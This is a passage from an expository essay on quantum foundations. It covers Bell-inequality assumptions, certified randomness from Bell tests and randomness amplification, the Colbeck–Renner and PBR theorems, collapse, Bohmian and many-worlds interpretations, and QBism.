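*Locality* is the assumption that the probabilities on each side depend only on λ and the local setting. A theory without it can let Alice's choice affect Bob's result instantly, as Bohm's theory does. That is hard to reconcile with relativity, in which people moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant measurements came first. The theory needs a preferred order of events that no experiment has revealed. It also has to explain why nobody can use the influence to send a message. Del Santo and Gisin review another theorem, which covers influences that travel faster than light but at a finite speed. If quantum predictions hold, such an influence would let people in some larger experiments send messages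 faster than light.

Giving up locality does not require determinism. In a common reading of quantum theory, the individual results are fundamentally random because nothing in the earlier state fixed them, yet Bob's probabilities given Alice's result differ from what they were before. This reading does not explain the correlation by a common cause. Neither does any other theory that relies on chance, since the inequality already allows for independent chance on each side.

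*Measurement independence*, or free choice, is the assumption that the settings are uncorrelated with λ. If it fails, pairs whose instructions would miss the target for a certain combination of settings can be rarer in trials where Alice and Bob choose that combination. The proportion of misses could then fall from 25% to the 15% that quantum theory predicts, without influence between the two sides. *Superdeterminism* explains the violation in this way, by supposing that earlier events fixed both the choices and λ so that they match. Another proposal is that a later choice of setting affects the earlier λ.

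Superdeterminism is a much stronger claim than determinism. In a deterministic world, Alice's choice has causes, but they need not be related to the particles. She could even use a pseudorandom generator, as long as its starting number is unrelated to λ. *About possible extensions of quantum theory* (Ghirardi and Romano, 2013) quotes Bell's remark that without such independence, separate parts of the world would be "deeply and conspiratorially entangled". Bell considered using apparently random radioactive devices and Swiss lottery machines to choose the settings, but granted that one could not be certain that any of them was independent of the particles.

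Experimenters have tried to make it less plausible that hidden variables are connected to the choice of measurement settings. In one set of tests, about 100,000 people chose the settings by playing an online game. In another, the settings depended on the colour of light that had left distant quasars billions of years earlier, so any such connection would have to be at least as old as that light. No experiment of this kind can exclude a connection that dates from the beginning of the universe.

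The best objection to superdeterminism is that it would undermine other experiments. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random so that healthier patients do not systematically receive the drug. By the same reasoning as superdeterminism, anyone could dismiss the result by claiming that a hidden cause controlled both the random numbers and the patients' health. Shimony, Horne and Clauser considered it wrong to worry about such a possibility unless somebody proposes a specific causal link. Superdeterminists must therefore explain why such hidden correlations appear in Bell experiments and not in drug trials, although this objection does not prove measurement independence.

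The assumption of measurement independence can also be weakened. Del Santo and Gisin report that any degree of it, however small, is enough to derive a suitable inequality, but complete dependence rules one out. Some experiments have no settings to choose. In one, three people form a triangle, each pair shares a source of entangled particles, and each person always makes the same measurement. If the three sources are independent, local hidden variables cannot produce some of the resulting correlations. This assumption about the sources takes the place of measurement independence. Devices that remember earlier rounds and have coordinated slightly beforehand can imitate a common source. Nobody can close this loophole, which Del Santo and Gisin compare to superdeterminism.

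The derivation also assumes a *single definite outcome*, since it treats each result as one number. According to the many-worlds interpretation, both results of a measurement occur, in different branches of the world. Nothing then has to determine which one occurs, and the inequality does not apply. However, proponents of this interpretation have to explain what it means for a result to have a probability of 85% if every possible result is certain to happen.

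### Why determinism survives

The experiments rule out local hidden variables, given measurement independence and single outcomes. Determinism remains possible because a nonlocal deterministic theory can reproduce the quantum predictions.

A simple model does so for the singlet. Let λ consist of two independent numbers, u and v, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Alice gets +1 if u is less than 1/2, and −1 otherwise. Bob gets the opposite result if v is less than (1 + cos θ)/2, and the same result otherwise. Since θ is the angle between their settings, Bob's result can depend on Alice's choice of setting. The average product of their results is −cos θ, as in quantum theory, and u, v and the settings determine every result.

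The probabilities in this model are epistemic by the λ test, because they come entirely from ignorance of u and v. The model is artificial and covers only one kind of experiment, but it still refutes the claim that a Bell violation proves fundamental chance.

It also shows why the variables would have to stay hidden. Suppose Bob knows u, and therefore Alice's result, and knows that v is 0.5. If his result is the opposite of hers, (1 + cos θ)/2 must be more than 0.5, so the angle θ between their settings is less than 90°. If the results match, the angle is 90° or more. Bob could then learn about Alice's setting before light from her could reach him. Without u and v he learns nothing about it, because his own results are +1 half the time for any θ.

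### From a violation to a limit on prediction

If nobody can send messages faster than light, then, a Bell violation limits how well anyone can predict the results. An eavesdropper who could always predict Alice's and Bob's results for every setting would have a list of instructions, and no list of instructions can produce an S above 2. *Quantum cryptography beyond quantum key distribution* notes that the relation between the violation and the unpredictability of the results can be quantified exactly. For an eavesdropper who is bound by quantum theory, the probability of guessing one of Alice's results correctly is at most

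1/2 + (1/2)√(2 − S²/4).

When S = 2, the square root is 1 and the eavesdropper may be right every time. When S = 2.271, S²/4 is about 1.289 and the square root is about 0.843, so the limit on the eavesdropper's chance of being right is about 0.92. When S = 2√2, the square root is 0 and the limit is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

Under the weaker assumption that physics does not allow faster-than-light messages, the eavesdropper's guessing probability is at most 3/2 − S/4.

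| S | Limit for a quantum eavesdropper | Limit without faster-than-light messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.271 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

These limits apply to the true value of S, but an experiment only estimates it, so a practical certificate must allow for statistical error. A raw result that someone could guess 92% of the time is also far from a fair coin toss, so the results have to pass through an *extractor*, a mathematical procedure that turns a long, partly predictable string into a shorter, almost perfectly unpredictable one.

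The limit does not depend on how the devices work, so even a device from a dishonest manufacturer can be certified. Statistical tests of the output cannot certify a device in this way, just as they could not show that the logistic map is deterministic. Galvão, de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Random Number Generators*, note that deterministic generators can pass the standard NIST and Diehard suites, although the starting number, or *seed*, fixes their entire output. A printed book of excellent random digits would pass too, as Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental randomness amplification*, but anyone with a copy could break a code based on it. Investigators have reconstructed a significant number of private encryption keys because the random numbers used to generate them were partly predictable.

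### The Colorado randomness beacon

A public randomness beacon regularly broadcasts random numbers that people can use for lotteries, jury selection or audits. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe one that takes its randomness from a Bell test in Boulder, Colorado. In its first 40 days, it produced 512 random bits in each of 7,434 successful attempts out of 7,454 (99.7%). Most of the 20 failures came from software errors in the equipment that recorded detection times.

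A laser and a crystal produce pairs of entangled photons, which travel through optical fibre to two stations about 110 metres apart. Random number generators at the stations choose the measurement settings while the photons are on their way. The detectors register about 81% of the photons, but closing the fair-sampling loophole with maximally entangled photons would require about 83%. The experiment therefore uses a less entangled state that tolerates greater losses. Measuring both photons along the vertical and horizontal directions finds both vertically polarized with probability 0.85 and both horizontally polarized with probability 0.15.

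Each attempt runs 15 million trials in about a minute. The analysis must certify at least 820 bits of unpredictability before the extractor can produce 512 nearly perfect random bits. On average the experiment reached this threshold in about 11 seconds, or 2.7 million trials, which is roughly 3,300 trials per bit of certified unpredictability. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the Bell test, says its first demonstrations needed months of preparation for a few hours of operation.

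Someone could still tamper with the numbers after a Bell test, so the beacon divides the work among NIST, the University of Colorado and an independent randomness service. Each publishes digital fingerprints of its data in a chain, in which each entry includes the previous one's fingerprint. The chains also include fingerprints from one another, so nobody can secretly change an old entry without also changing the others' records. Before NIST collects the data, the university must state how it will analyse them. It must then commit to the data before the independent service releases the seed for the extractor.

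Kavuri and colleagues list four assumptions behind the claim that nobody could have known the raw results in advance: signals cannot travel faster than light, the settings are independent of the devices, the measurements of time and distance are accurate, and the recording equipment is secure and records the results correctly. The final bits also require a seed that is independent of the raw results. Under these assumptions, the error in the certificate is at most 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10²⁰. That figure does not include the probability that an assumption is false.

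### Making good randomness from bad

Using a Bell test to certify randomness may seem circular, because the test itself needs random settings. The beacon avoids part of this problem because the settings can be public after the trial, but they must still be unpredictable beforehand from any information in the devices. *Randomness amplification* starts with settings that might be partly predictable from that information.

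A source has *bias* μ if someone who knows all its earlier bits, and anything else available before the next one, can guess that next bit with probability at most 1/2 + μ. Such a source can be worse than a coin with a fixed bias, because the more likely result may change from one bit to the next. Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1986 that no ordinary computation can reduce the bias of every such source, but a Bell test can if it uses an inequality that allows for biased settings.

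To see how, write the results as 0 and 1. Suppose a pair carries instructions to give 0 on both sides if both settings are 0. Its instructions must then include at least one of the following:

- Bob gets 1 if Alice's setting is 0 and his is 1.
- Alice gets 1 if her setting is 1 and Bob's is 0.
- Both get 0 if both settings are 1.

In the first two cases the other person still gets 0. If all combinations of settings are equally likely, two zeros with both settings at 0 cannot occur more often in the long run than the three listed events combined. A bias in the settings could make this result more frequent. If μ is 0.75%, every combination has a probability between 0.4925² and 0.5075², or about 0.243 and 0.258. Two zeros with both settings at 0 can then occur at most 6% more often than the other three events combined. A larger excess rules out local instructions, even for devices that can exploit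 the bias.

The ETH Zurich group tested this with an improved version of its superconducting circuits. Kulikov and colleagues report 1,342,177,280 trials in about nine hours, with an S of 2.271 and a clear violation of the inequality that allows for bias. The process turned 5,368,709,120 imperfect bits into 45,025,658 bits that are perfectly random except for a failure probability of 10⁻¹². That is fewer than one bit for every hundred used, but the loss matters little if imperfect bits are easy to produce.

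The certificate assumes that the source's bias is at most 0.75%. Nobody can measure this bias, because it depends on what the best possible eavesdropper could predict. Tests can only reveal a source that is clearly worse than the assumed limit. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification*, a 2024 preprint by the same group, reports that the manufacturer puts the excess predictability below 0.001%, which leaves a large margin if the manufacturer is right.

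The group trusted the generators up to the stated bias, the equipment that recorded and processed the results, the clocks that verified the timing, and the computer that ran the extractor. The source also had to be isolated from the Bell test while it supplied the extractor's seed. The group did not need to trust the circuits, the refrigerators or most of the control electronics. Using the bits for a secret key, though not for a public lottery, also requires that nothing leak out of the laboratory.

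Randomness amplification still works if measurement independence fails slightly, so that the state of the devices predicts each setting a little better than chance. It doesn't answer a superdeterminist who thinks that this state predicts the settings perfectly.

### Could a better theory predict more?

A certificate applies to particular devices. In *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, Colbeck and Renner (2011) argue much more generally that no additional information could improve on the probabilities of quantum theory, let alone make the outcomes certain.

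Chemists once knew only that chlorine had an atomic mass of about 35.5. The discovery of isotopes showed that about three-quarters of its atoms have mass 35 and the rest 37. A theory beyond quantum mechanics might similarly improve predictions by adding a variable Z that changes a probability of 1/2 to 3/4 for some particles and 1/4 for others.

Colbeck and Renner argue that this is impossible if two assumptions hold. The first is that people can choose measurements freely, meaning that a setting is uncorrelated with everything outside its *future light cone*, the region that light or anything slower could reach from it. The second is that quantum theory correctly predicts measurement statistics and can describe the measuring process itself, at least on a small scale and for a short time.

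In the first of the proof's three steps, the free-choice assumption implies that Alice's choice cannot change the probabilities of Bob's results, and Bob's choice cannot change the probabilities of Alice's, even for someone who knows Z.

The second step uses a maximally entangled pair and a chain of 2N settings, alternately Alice's and Bob's, each rotated slightly from the one before. Results for neighbouring settings nearly always agree, but results for the first and last settings nearly always differ. Suppose Z made +1 more likely for the first setting. The agreement between neighbours would then make +1 more likely for every setting in the chain, including the last. But the last result nearly always differs from the first, so −1 would have to be more likely there. Both can be true only if Z makes almost no difference to the probabilities.

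The probabilities of the rare exceptions add up to

I = 2N sin²(π/4N) ≤ π²/(8N),

and someone who knows Z can guess a result with probability at most 1/2 + I/2. For N = 2 this is 0.79, the same as the last entry in the table of guessing limits. It falls to about 0.56 for N = 10 and 0.506 for N = 100, and approaches 1/2 as N increases. A real experiment cannot reach this limit exactly, because small errors accumulate along a long chain.

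The third step extends the result from maximally entangled pairs to every quantum measurement. Colbeck and Renner treat each measurement as a process that entangles the system with the apparatus. They then add another measurement, so that the combined results are all equally likely, and apply the second step to those results.

They conclude that quantum randomness is inherent and that the universe is not deterministic. But they acknowledge that nobody can rule out a deterministic universe in which free choice is an illusion, and that Bohm's theory violates their first assumption. So their argument supports fundamental chance only for those who accept that assumption.

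Ghirardi and Romano object that Colbeck and Renner's definition demands much more than free choice. In the model with u and v, nothing prevents Alice from choosing her setting freely. Yet someone who knows u, v, Bob's setting and his result can learn something about her choice. Bob's measurement lies outside the future light cone of her choice, so by that definition the choice is not free. Ghirardi and Romano think free choice should require only that the settings be independent of each other and of the particles' complete state. In their view, the stronger condition rules out deterministic theories from the start, because Bell's theorem already requires any such theory to let one side's setting affect the other side's result.

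Colbeck and Renner (2013) reply in *A short note on the concept of free choice* that freedom makes sense only relative to a causal order. An experimenter's choice ought to affect the result of the experiment, so we cannot require the choice to be uncorrelated with everything. They call a choice free if it is correlated only with things in its causal future, and they use relativity to determine what that future contains. Bell similarly described free variables as having "implications only in their future light cones".

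The reply shows that the definition is reasonable, but it does not show that Bohm's theory is incompatible with free will in the ordinary sense. Someone who believes in instant influences will place Bob's result in the causal future of Alice's choice, and by that standard her choice is free. Colbeck and Renner allow in their original paper that one might prefer a weaker condition in a world with a universal time. The disagreement is about whether hidden causes must respect relativity. If they need not, hidden information can determine the results, though perhaps nobody can obtain it and use it to make predictions.

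Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, accepts the argument for maximally entangled pairs and instead finds the mistake in its extension to other measurements. The extension transforms an ordinary measurement into one on maximally entangled pairs, whose outcomes no theory can predict better than quantum mechanics does. According to Lin, this step assumes that the transformation changes every rival theory's predictive power in the same way as quantum theory's, which is what Colbeck and Renner needed to prove.

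If Lin is right, no theory can improve on a quantum probability of 1/2 for a measurement with two results, as long as the theory's accessible information does not allow faster-than-light messages. Improvement is possible for probabilities between 1/2 and certainty. For example, if a qubit's spin points in a known direction, measuring along that direction gives a certain result, and measuring at right angles to it gives either result with probability 1/2. At an angle in between, quantum theory might give the result +1 a probability of 0.85, and a better theory could divide such qubits into a group with a higher probability of +1 and a group with a lower one. The quantum correlations limit how much the groups can differ.

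Lin also disagrees with Ghirardi and Romano, who traced the problem to a requirement that the additional information be independent of the settings and results. Colbeck and Renner never assumed this. Lin does rely on explicit models by Ghirardi and Romano in which accessible information improves some predictions without allowing faster-than-light messages. These models matter because a single valid counterexample would refute the general theorem, wherever the error in its proof lay. To be valid, they must satisfy both of the theorem's assumptions, and the second requires that quantum theory can describe the measuring process. Lin's criticism does not affect the second step of the proof, so the case against better predictions remains strongest for maximally entangled pairs.

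## Reading quantum probabilities under each interpretation

Quantum theory describes a system by its *quantum state* ψ. For a qubit with possible results 0 and 1, we can write ψ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The *amplitudes* a and b may be complex numbers, and |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the states that give results 0 and 1, respectively, with certainty. The *Born rule* gives result 0 the probability |a|² and result 1 the probability |b|². The main interpretations give the same probabilities, at least for every experiment done so far, but differ on what the probabilities describe and why the rule holds.

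### Uncertain results and uncertain states

Suppose a measurement will find an atom in the left half of a box with probability 1/2. We can ask whether the complete state λ already settles the result. The answer is independent of whether ψ describes the atom itself or only what someone knows about it. In Bohm's theory, for example, ψ is real, but the probabilities express ignorance because the atom also has a position that nobody knows.

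Einstein discussed both questions in letters from 1935, which Weinstein (2025) reconstructs in *Einstein's 1935 Letters to Schrödinger and Popper*. Einstein wrote to Schrödinger that if a ball is in one of two boxes, a probability of 1/2 for each is an incomplete description. A complete description would specify whether the ball is in the first box. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that a deterministic theory could not produce statistical laws. Einstein replied that the theory of gases does produce them, and that this requires only ignorance of the initial state.

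Einstein's argument about the quantum state ψ starts with two entangled particles that are far apart. The choice of measurement on one determines which state the theory assigns to the other. If that choice cannot affect the distant particle, two different states describe the same real situation, so ψ is not a complete description.

The simplest way to treat ψ as knowledge is to suppose that each atom has an ordinary position and momentum, and that ψ summarises what we know about them. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) explains why this fails when atoms pass through a barrier with two slits. At a point on the screen behind the barrier, the quantum state is ψ₁ + ψ₂, with one part for each slit, and the probability of arrival is proportional to |ψ₁ + ψ₂|². Where ψ₁ = 0.1 and ψ₂ = −0.1, this squared value would be 0.01 with either slit open alone, but it is 0 with both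 open. If each atom went through one slit and the other made no difference, opening a second slit could not stop atoms from arriving there. A less ordinary underlying state λ might still allow ψ to express knowledge, and the PBR theorem addresses this possibility.

### The PBR theorem

Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published the theorem in 2012. They assumed that every system has a complete state λ, and that preparing a system in quantum state ψ produces each λ with some probability. If ψ only expresses knowledge, two different quantum states can sometimes produce the same λ. Similarly, if one machine deals a random red card and another deals a random ace, either could deal the ace of hearts.

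Consider the state |0⟩ and the state |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, which gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two separate devices each prepare a qubit in one of these states, so there are four possible preparations. A joint measurement on both qubits then gives one of four results. PBR found a measurement for which quantum theory predicts these probabilities:

| Preparation | Result A | Result B | Result C | Result D |
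|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 and + | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| + and 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| + and + | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Each preparation makes a different result impossible. Suppose that, whichever state a device prepares, there is a probability of at least 0.1 that the qubit has a λ compatible with both |0⟩ and |+⟩. If the devices are independent, both qubits have such a λ in at least 1% of trials. In those trials, their complete states are compatible with all four preparations, so none of the four results is possible, yet the measurement must give one of them. The same contradiction follows from any overlap greater than zero, and PBR used more copies to extend the argument to any two different quantum states.

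The argument assumes *preparation independence*, meaning that separately prepared systems have statistically independent complete states. Del Santo and Gisin point out that this is stronger than it may appear, because it also requires that the two λs contain no coordinated instructions for a later joint measurement. By dropping the assumption, physicists have built models that reproduce quantum theory and in which ψ partly represents knowledge.

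Those models lose much of their appeal because they can't fully explain why some quantum states are hard to tell apart. Treating ψ as knowledge is attractive partly because it could explain this difficulty. For example, the best measurement for telling |0⟩ from |+⟩ identifies the state correctly only about 85% of the time. An overlap of 29% would account for this, since someone who knew λ would still have to guess in 29% of cases and would be wrong in half of them. However, for some states of systems with four or more distinguishable levels, overlap can explain only an arbitrarily small part of the difficulty.

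A single qubit seemed to be an exception, because a model from 1967 completely explains its standard measurements. Ray, Chaturvedi and Saha (2025) tested the idea with a guessing game in *No-go theorem for maximally ψ-epistemic models using two pure states*. A player receives one of two quantum states and is rewarded for naming it correctly, penalized for an error, or given a smaller fixed reward for declining to guess. For suitable states and rewards, a player who knew λ would do better than any quantum measurement allows. Overlap therefore cannot explain all the difficulty of telling the states apart, even for a single qubit. This argument does not require preparation independence.

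The theorem does not affect views that reject the existence of λ, such as QBism and some Copenhagen views. It also does not settle whether results are chancy. ψ belongs to the physical world in both GRW and Bohm's theory, but chance is fundamental only in GRW.

### Collapse theories make chance fundamental

Textbook quantum theory has two rules for how ψ changes. Between measurements, ψ changes smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. At a measurement, it jumps, or *collapses*, to a state that matches the result. The *measurement problem* is that a measuring device is made of atoms, so it should also obey the first rule, but that rule does not produce a single result.

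In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a single law, now called GRW, in which collapse happens spontaneously. Each proton or neutron has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second of collapsing, or once in 300 million years on average. A collapse multiplies ψ by a bell-shaped curve about 10⁻⁷ metres wide, which makes ψ almost zero outside a region roughly a thousand atoms across. Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber built the Born rule into the law by making the curve most likely to be centred where |ψ|² is large. If ψ has 85% of its squared size at one place and 15% at another far away, the collapse happens at the first with probability 0.85.

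An isolated atom will almost never collapse during an experiment. But a pointer on a measuring device contains about 10²³ protons and neutrons, so about ten million of them collapse every second. If the pointer is in a superposition of two positions, a single collapse localises the whole pointer, because its particles are entangled. The device therefore shows one result within about a ten-millionth of a second.

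In GRW, λ is ψ itself, and ψ does not determine when or where the next collapse will happen, so the theory's probabilities are fundamental by the λ test. One objection is that the bell-shaped curve never reaches zero, so a trace of the other pointer position remains. If the positions are a centimetre apart, the trace has a relative weight of roughly e^(−10¹⁰). Defenders usually reply that the theory describes how matter is spread through space, and that almost all the pointer's matter is in one place.

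Critics also object that the rate and width are new constants that nobody has derived from anything else, but these constants make the theory testable. Each collapse gives particles a slight kick, so matter should warm up very slowly and charged particles should emit faint X-rays. Most experimental limits apply to a later version called *continuous spontaneous localization* (CSL), in which a weak random field replaces the sudden collapses. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, a set of germanium detectors deep underground in South Dakota, found no such X-rays. In 2025 the XENONnT detector in Italy tightened the limits on the collapse rate by about a factor of 100. If the random field is equally strong at all frequencies, this result excludes the rate and width originally proposed for CSL, which are similar to GRW's. A field without the highest frequencies would produce fewer X-rays and could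 still be consistent with the result.

Interference experiments test collapse more directly but are less sensitive. A Vienna group has made sodium clusters of more than 7,000 atoms interfere with themselves. Each cluster has about 170,000 protons and neutrons, so at GRW's rate it would collapse only about once every 2,000 years. Physicists cannot protect the theory from every such test by making collapses ever rarer, because large objects would then stay in superpositions too long.

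### Bohm's unknown positions

Louis de Broglie presented an early version of the pilot-wave theory in 1927, and David Bohm developed it in 1952. Particles always have definite positions, and ψ guides them. For one particle moving along a line, the velocity is

v = (ħ/m) Im[(1/ψ) ∂ψ/∂x],

where m is the mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and Im means the imaginary part. The positions and ψ together determine the future, so λ includes both. The outcome probabilities are epistemic, because they come from not knowing the positions.

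The Born rule holds in this theory if particles are distributed according to |ψ|², a condition called *quantum equilibrium*. Once it holds, it continues to hold. If ρ is the density of particles over many repetitions of an experiment, conservation of particles requires

∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρv)/∂x.

The Schrödinger equation implies that |ψ|² changes by the same formula. Two densities that start equal and change by the same formula stay equal, just as dye spread evenly through water stays even as the water flows.

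A free particle with a bell-shaped ψ is a simple example. According to Bohm's equation, the particle moves outward in proportion as ψ spreads. A particle that starts one standard deviation to the right of the centre is still one standard deviation to the right when ψ is ten times as wide. A distribution of particles that matches |ψ|² at the start therefore continues to match it. But if the distribution started half as wide as |ψ|², it would always be half as wide as |ψ|², and the Born rule would never hold.

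Bohmians must therefore explain why equilibrium held at the start. Bonds and colleagues contrast two answers. In one, Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì argued that Born-rule frequencies are typical, as the melting of ice is, if |ψ|² for the whole universe measures how common different initial arrangements are. They chose this measure because the motion preserves it, but critics consider the argument close to circular.

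Antony Valentini instead suggested that the early universe may have been out of equilibrium and approached it later, much as a gas spreads through a room. Simulations show this happening for particles guided by more complicated quantum states, but the free particle shows that it does not always happen. Valentini also has to assume that the initial distribution had no very fine structure. His proposal has the advantage of being testable, because any matter still out of equilibrium would violate the Born rule. I find it the more informative explanation, but nobody has found such matter.

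In 2025 Sharoglazova, Klaers and colleagues reported an experiment in *Nature* that they said challenged Bohm's theory. They studied photons that behaved like particles of mass m in a thin cavity. The photons reached a barrier higher than their kinetic energy, beyond which ψ fades with distance. *Tunneling photons pose no challenge to Bohmian mechanics* (2025) describes a second channel that ran beside the first behind the barrier, so that photons could leak across. The experimenters used this leakage as a clock. They measured how far forward the photons had travelled as they leaked across and inferred a speed of √(2|Δ|/m), where |Δ| is the photons' energy shortfall. Bohm's equation instead gives a forward speed of zero where ψ fades like this.

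In reply, *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (2025) pointed out that Bohm's theory gives the same quantum states and Born distributions as standard quantum theory, and therefore the same leakage, so the experiment could not contradict one theory without contradicting the other. The experimenters defended their method in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025). In June 2026, Wogan's *Experiment that may or may not disprove Bohmian mechanics* reported that the debate was continuing. A month later, *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* (2026) traced the conflict to an assumption, false in both theories, that was used to infer the speed.

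The critics have the better argument. The detectors recorded where photons were, not how fast each one moved, and both theories make the same predictions about position. The experiment therefore gives no evidence against Bohm's theory, although it shows how strange Bohmian velocities can be.

A more serious objection is that the theory covers too little physics. Wallace argues that Bohm's theory and collapse theories work only for slowly moving particles without electromagnetic radiation, and that neither has a satisfactory version of quantum field theory, on which most quantum predictions depend. Supporters have made preliminary progress on field theories, but Wallace considers this work a difficult research programme rather than a new interpretation of existing physics.

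### Probability when every result occurs

Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s that ψ never collapses. If so, an observer who measures a qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ also enters a superposition, seeing 0 in one part and 1 in the other. *Decoherence*, the spread of entanglement into the surroundings, prevents these parts from noticeably interfering with each other. They develop like separate worlds and are the branches of the many-worlds interpretation.

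Since every result is certain to occur, a probability of 0.85 can't describe how likely a result is to occur. Some supporters say it describes *self-locating uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about where one is in the world. Suppose an observer falls asleep before a measurement, and the result determines which of two identical rooms the observer will wake in. After the measurement, there is an observer in each room, with the result in a sealed envelope beside the bed. Each may know everything about ψ and still not know which result is in their envelope. This ignorance is real, but it begins only after branching, and people also use probabilities before then.

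We cannot find the probabilities by counting branches. Wallace explains that branches have no definite number, since a more detailed description can turn 100 branches into 10,000. Counting one branch per result would also give each result of a two-result measurement a probability of 1/2, contrary to experiment. Many-worlds supporters instead use *branch weight*, the squared size of a branch's amplitude. Wallace identifies objective probability with this weight.

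### Deriving the Born rule

Many physicists would like to prove that branch weights must be probabilities. Wojciech Zurek's proof begins with a qubit entangled with its environment in the state

(|0⟩|E₀⟩ + |1⟩|E₁⟩)/√2.

Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of results 0 and 1. If we swap |0⟩ and |1⟩ in the qubit alone, 0 now accompanies E₁, so the probability of 0 becomes p₁. If we then swap E₀ and E₁ in the environment, the original state returns, and the probability of 0 is p₀ again. But an operation on the environment alone should not affect the qubit's results, so p₀ = p₁, and both are 1/2.

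When the amplitudes are unequal, we can use an auxiliary system to split a large term into smaller ones. Suppose 0 has weight 2/3 and 1 has weight 1/3. Splitting the 0 term into two equal parts gives three terms of equal weight, so each has probability 1/3. Two of them contain 0, so 0 has probability 2/3.

David Deutsch's 1999 proof uses bets instead of swaps. A person receives a payment that depends on the result of a measurement, and the proof derives how much this game is worth to them. Deutsch assumes, for example, that one payment of a + b is worth the same as separate payments of a and b, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For two equal amplitudes, these rules make the game worth the average of the two payments, and splitting extends the result to unequal amplitudes. Wallace later developed a more careful proof that a rational person in a branching world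 must match their credences to the branch weights.

In *Summing to Uncertainty*, Zhang (2026) looks for *additivity* in five such derivations. Additivity means that the probability of getting one of several mutually exclusive results is the sum of their probabilities.

- Andrew Gleason's theorem of 1957 assumes it openly. It proves that, for systems with at least three distinguishable states, only the Born rule gives every complete measurement a total probability of 1 without making a result's probability depend on what else is measured.
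- Paul Busch's version of 2003 also covers qubits, but it assumes a stronger additivity that applies to a wider class of measurements.
- Deutsch relies on it without stating it, by assuming that adding a fixed amount to every payment adds the same amount to the value of the game.
- Zurek assumes only that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Zhang finds that this is enough for weights that are fractions, such as 2/3, but not for irrational ones.
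- James Hartle tried to derive the rule from frequencies in infinitely many repetitions, without additivity. Zhang finds that the argument gives conflicting answers for a random mixture of quantum states, and that adding additivity removes the conflict.

Some of the five proofs weaken the assumption of additivity or leave it out, but those proofs have gaps. Zhang mainly studied the original versions and left Wallace's improved proof for later work.

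Additivity alone is not enough either. Zhang describes a rule that squares each Born probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, turning 2/3 and 1/3 into 0.8 and 0.2. This rule agrees with the Born rule when the weights are equal, and Deutsch's conditions do not exclude it for an isolated qubit. To exclude it, the proof must also assume that adding an auxiliary system, as in the splitting step, leaves the probability unchanged.

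Additivity is a mild requirement for anything we already call a probability, so the proofs give good reasons to use the Born rule if quantum results have probabilities at all. They give weaker reasons to think that branch weights are probabilities when all the branches exist.

Bonds and colleagues instead try to derive quantum probabilities using the method of arbitrary functions, which also explains the odds in roulette. They study a particle spread over two wells separated by a barrier, where a tiny disturbance can make it settle in one well without any special collapse law. They treat the disturbance as random and show that a wide class of distributions leads to the Born probabilities over long times and as Planck's constant becomes negligible. The result covers only a simple model with two outcomes, and as with roulette, it still requires a starting distribution.

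### The 2026 dispute over many worlds

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that no many-worlds theory can account for the Born rule. They compare branch weights with the proportions of different colored marbles in a jar. If 43 of 100 marbles are red, the fraction 0.43 becomes a probability only when someone draws a marble. Nobody draws a branch, since all of them exist. They also think supporters cannot just add the Born rule as a law, because branches are not among the basic things the theory's laws describe.

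Critics find a similar gap in the arguments about rationality. A person who ignores the Born rule will succeed in some branches, and we cannot dismiss those branches as improbable before explaining what probability means. Supporters sometimes argue that anyone who ignores the rule will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but the loss is not guaranteed, because in some branches the bookmaker never collects.

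*Does Probability Require a Single History?* (Baxter, 2026) answers by postulating that branch weight is an objective probability. Every result exists, so the probability concerns which result a future observer will have on record. Suppose a dealer deals one ace to each of four players. Someone will certainly receive the ace of spades, but each player has a 1/4 probability of receiving it. The comparison is imperfect because the players are different people before the deal, while one observer branches into several. Baxter accepts this difference but argues that probability does not require a separate earlier person for each result.

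Baxter also explains how such a law could be tested. Suppose each trial gives A with branch weight 0.9 and B with branch weight 0.1. After 100 trials, sequences with between 85 and 95 As have a total branch weight of about 0.94, but they make up only about 2 in 10 trillion of all possible sequences. An observer can compare the Born law with a rival by checking which gives the recorded sequence a higher probability.

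I think Baxter successfully answers the demand for a derivation, because GRW also postulates its probabilities. But the theories still differ. In GRW, a probability of 0.85 is how likely something is to happen, which is what people ordinarily mean by chance. In many worlds, we must accept that an observer who gets a low-weight result is just as real as one who gets a high-weight result, yet less probable. Adlam and Barandes find this unintelligible, while Wallace thinks we should revise our idea of probability to fit a successful theory.

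### QBism and credences without hidden facts

QBism, which began as "quantum Bayesianism", treats both ψ and the probabilities calculated from it as one person's credences about future experiences. On this view, a measurement is an action by that person, and the result is the experience that follows (McKeever and Nazir, *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, 2026). Two people can assign different quantum states to the same atom without either being wrong. QBists do not think either of them is missing a λ, so the probabilities are subjective but not epistemic.

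QBists interpret the Born rule as advice about how one's credences should fit together. Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack illustrate this with a reference measurement. For a qubit, it has four possible results, corresponding to four evenly spaced quantum states. Let pᵢ be a person's credence in result i of the reference measurement, and let rᵢ be the credence in result 0 of a second measurement if it follows result i. If the person will actually carry out both, ordinary probability theory gives result 0 the credence

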